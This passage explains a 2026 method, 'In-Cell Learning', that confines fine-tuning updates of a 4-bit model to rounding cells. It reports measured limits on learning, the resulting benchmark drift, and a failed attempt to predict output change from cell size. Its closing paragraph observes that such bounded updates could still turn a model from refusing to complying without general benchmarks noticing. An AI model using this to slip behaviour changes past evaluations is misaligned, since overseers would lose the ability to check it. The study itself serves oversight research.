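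*In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses rounding to set a limit on how far each weight can move. Developers often shrink a model by quantisation, which stores each weight less precisely. In a 4-bit model, each weight takes one of 16 levels, multiplied by a scale shared across a block of weights. Suppose three neighbouring levels, after scaling, are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Any value between 0.25 and 0.35 rounds to 0.3, and Liu and colleagues call that interval a cell. If an update keeps a weight within its cell, the weight still rounds to the same stored value.

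Their method runs the model with the weights

w = w₀ + M tanh(s BA)

Here w₀ is the released weight, BA is a low-rank product, as in LoRA, and s is a constant. M is the distance from w₀ to the nearer edge of its cell, minus a small safety margin. Because tanh always lies between −1 and 1, training can't push a weight out of its cell. The update is a separate file, so deleting it restores the released model.

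Each update starts where the last one stopped, so the room shrinks on average. In the example, a weight of 0.3 has room of 0.05. If the first update moves it to 0.32, only 0.03 is left. A later move back towards the middle can restore some room.

To measure the decline, Liu and colleagues taught Qwen3-1.7B four sets of 500 facts in turn, without replaying earlier sets.

| Set | Facts recalled just after training | Average room left |
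|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.9% | 0.00301 |
| 2 | 42.7% | 0.00249 |
| 3 | 35.8% | 0.00205 |
| 4 | 29.7% | 0.00169 |

Each update after the first left about 82.5 percent of the previous room, so β = 0.825. The amount learned fell at nearly the same rate. If a₁ is the amount learned from the first set and the pattern continues for ever, the total is

a₁ + a₁β + a₁β² + … = a₁/(1 − β) = 50.9/0.175 ≈ 291 percent of a set

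That total is 5.7 times the number of facts the model learned in the first update, or about 1,450 facts. After n updates, the model has learned a share 1 − βⁿ of the total. With β = 0.825, β¹² is about 0.099, so the model learns about 90 percent of the total in the first twelve updates.

The argument for limited drift needs this kind of ceiling, and this one is based on a measured rate. The sum even includes facts that the model later forgets. By the end of the fourth set, the model had learned about 800 facts but could recall only about 385.

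The exact figure is less certain than the arithmetic suggests. In Qwen3-8B, which learned with replay, β was between 0.64 and 0.72 and fell as training went on, so the formula would overstate how much the model could still learn. Shrinking room also explains only part of the decline in recall. In a six-set control where the room never shrank, recall of each new set still fell from 54.6 to 27.1 percent, compared with 54.8 to 18.2 percent in the ordinary version. Liu and colleagues attribute most of the decline to tanh, which flattens near the edges of a cell and leaves little gradient for training.

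An operator can also lift the ceiling by rounding the current weights into a new 4-bit file and starting again from there. When Liu and colleagues did this halfway through the four sets, it restored nearly all the room for change and altered 19 percent of the stored values. This works much like Nvidia's hard resets, except that it changes the released file, which anyone with both files can see. Liu and colleagues treat the new file as a major version, which makes it a natural point for a full evaluation.

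Testing only then isn't enough, because the model's behaviour can change a good deal while every weight stays in its cell. After Qwen3-8B had learned one set of facts, its score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages, fell from 67.7 to 59.5 percent. In another case, training had already gone badly wrong, and forcing the weights back into their cells didn't repair the model. Its perplexity, roughly the number of tokens it is choosing between at each step, was about 2 million, compared with about 11 for the released model. Liu and colleagues state that the released model's test results don't carry over to the updated one.

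They also tried to calculate the change in behaviour from the size of the cells. For small updates,

KL ≈ ½ δᵀFδ

where δ is the list of weight changes and F, the Fisher matrix, records how sensitive the model's output probabilities are to those changes. The full matrix has an entry for every pair of weights, far too many to compute, so they used only the entries for single weights. The estimate was too low by a factor of 16 when random changes used an eighth of the available range, and by a factor of 383 when they used all of it. Knowing how far each weight can move therefore didn't tell them how far the outputs would move.

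A gentler setting kept behaviour closer to the original. After six sets of facts, Qwen3-1.7B's scores on four standard tests were within half a point of where they started, but it retained only a third as many facts as with the usual setting. The tests measured general ability, not refusals. Room for 1,450 facts is far more than a model needs to switch from refusing to complying, because it can already comply. Liu and colleagues wrote only facts into the cells, but note that the same room could in principle hold a change in behaviour.
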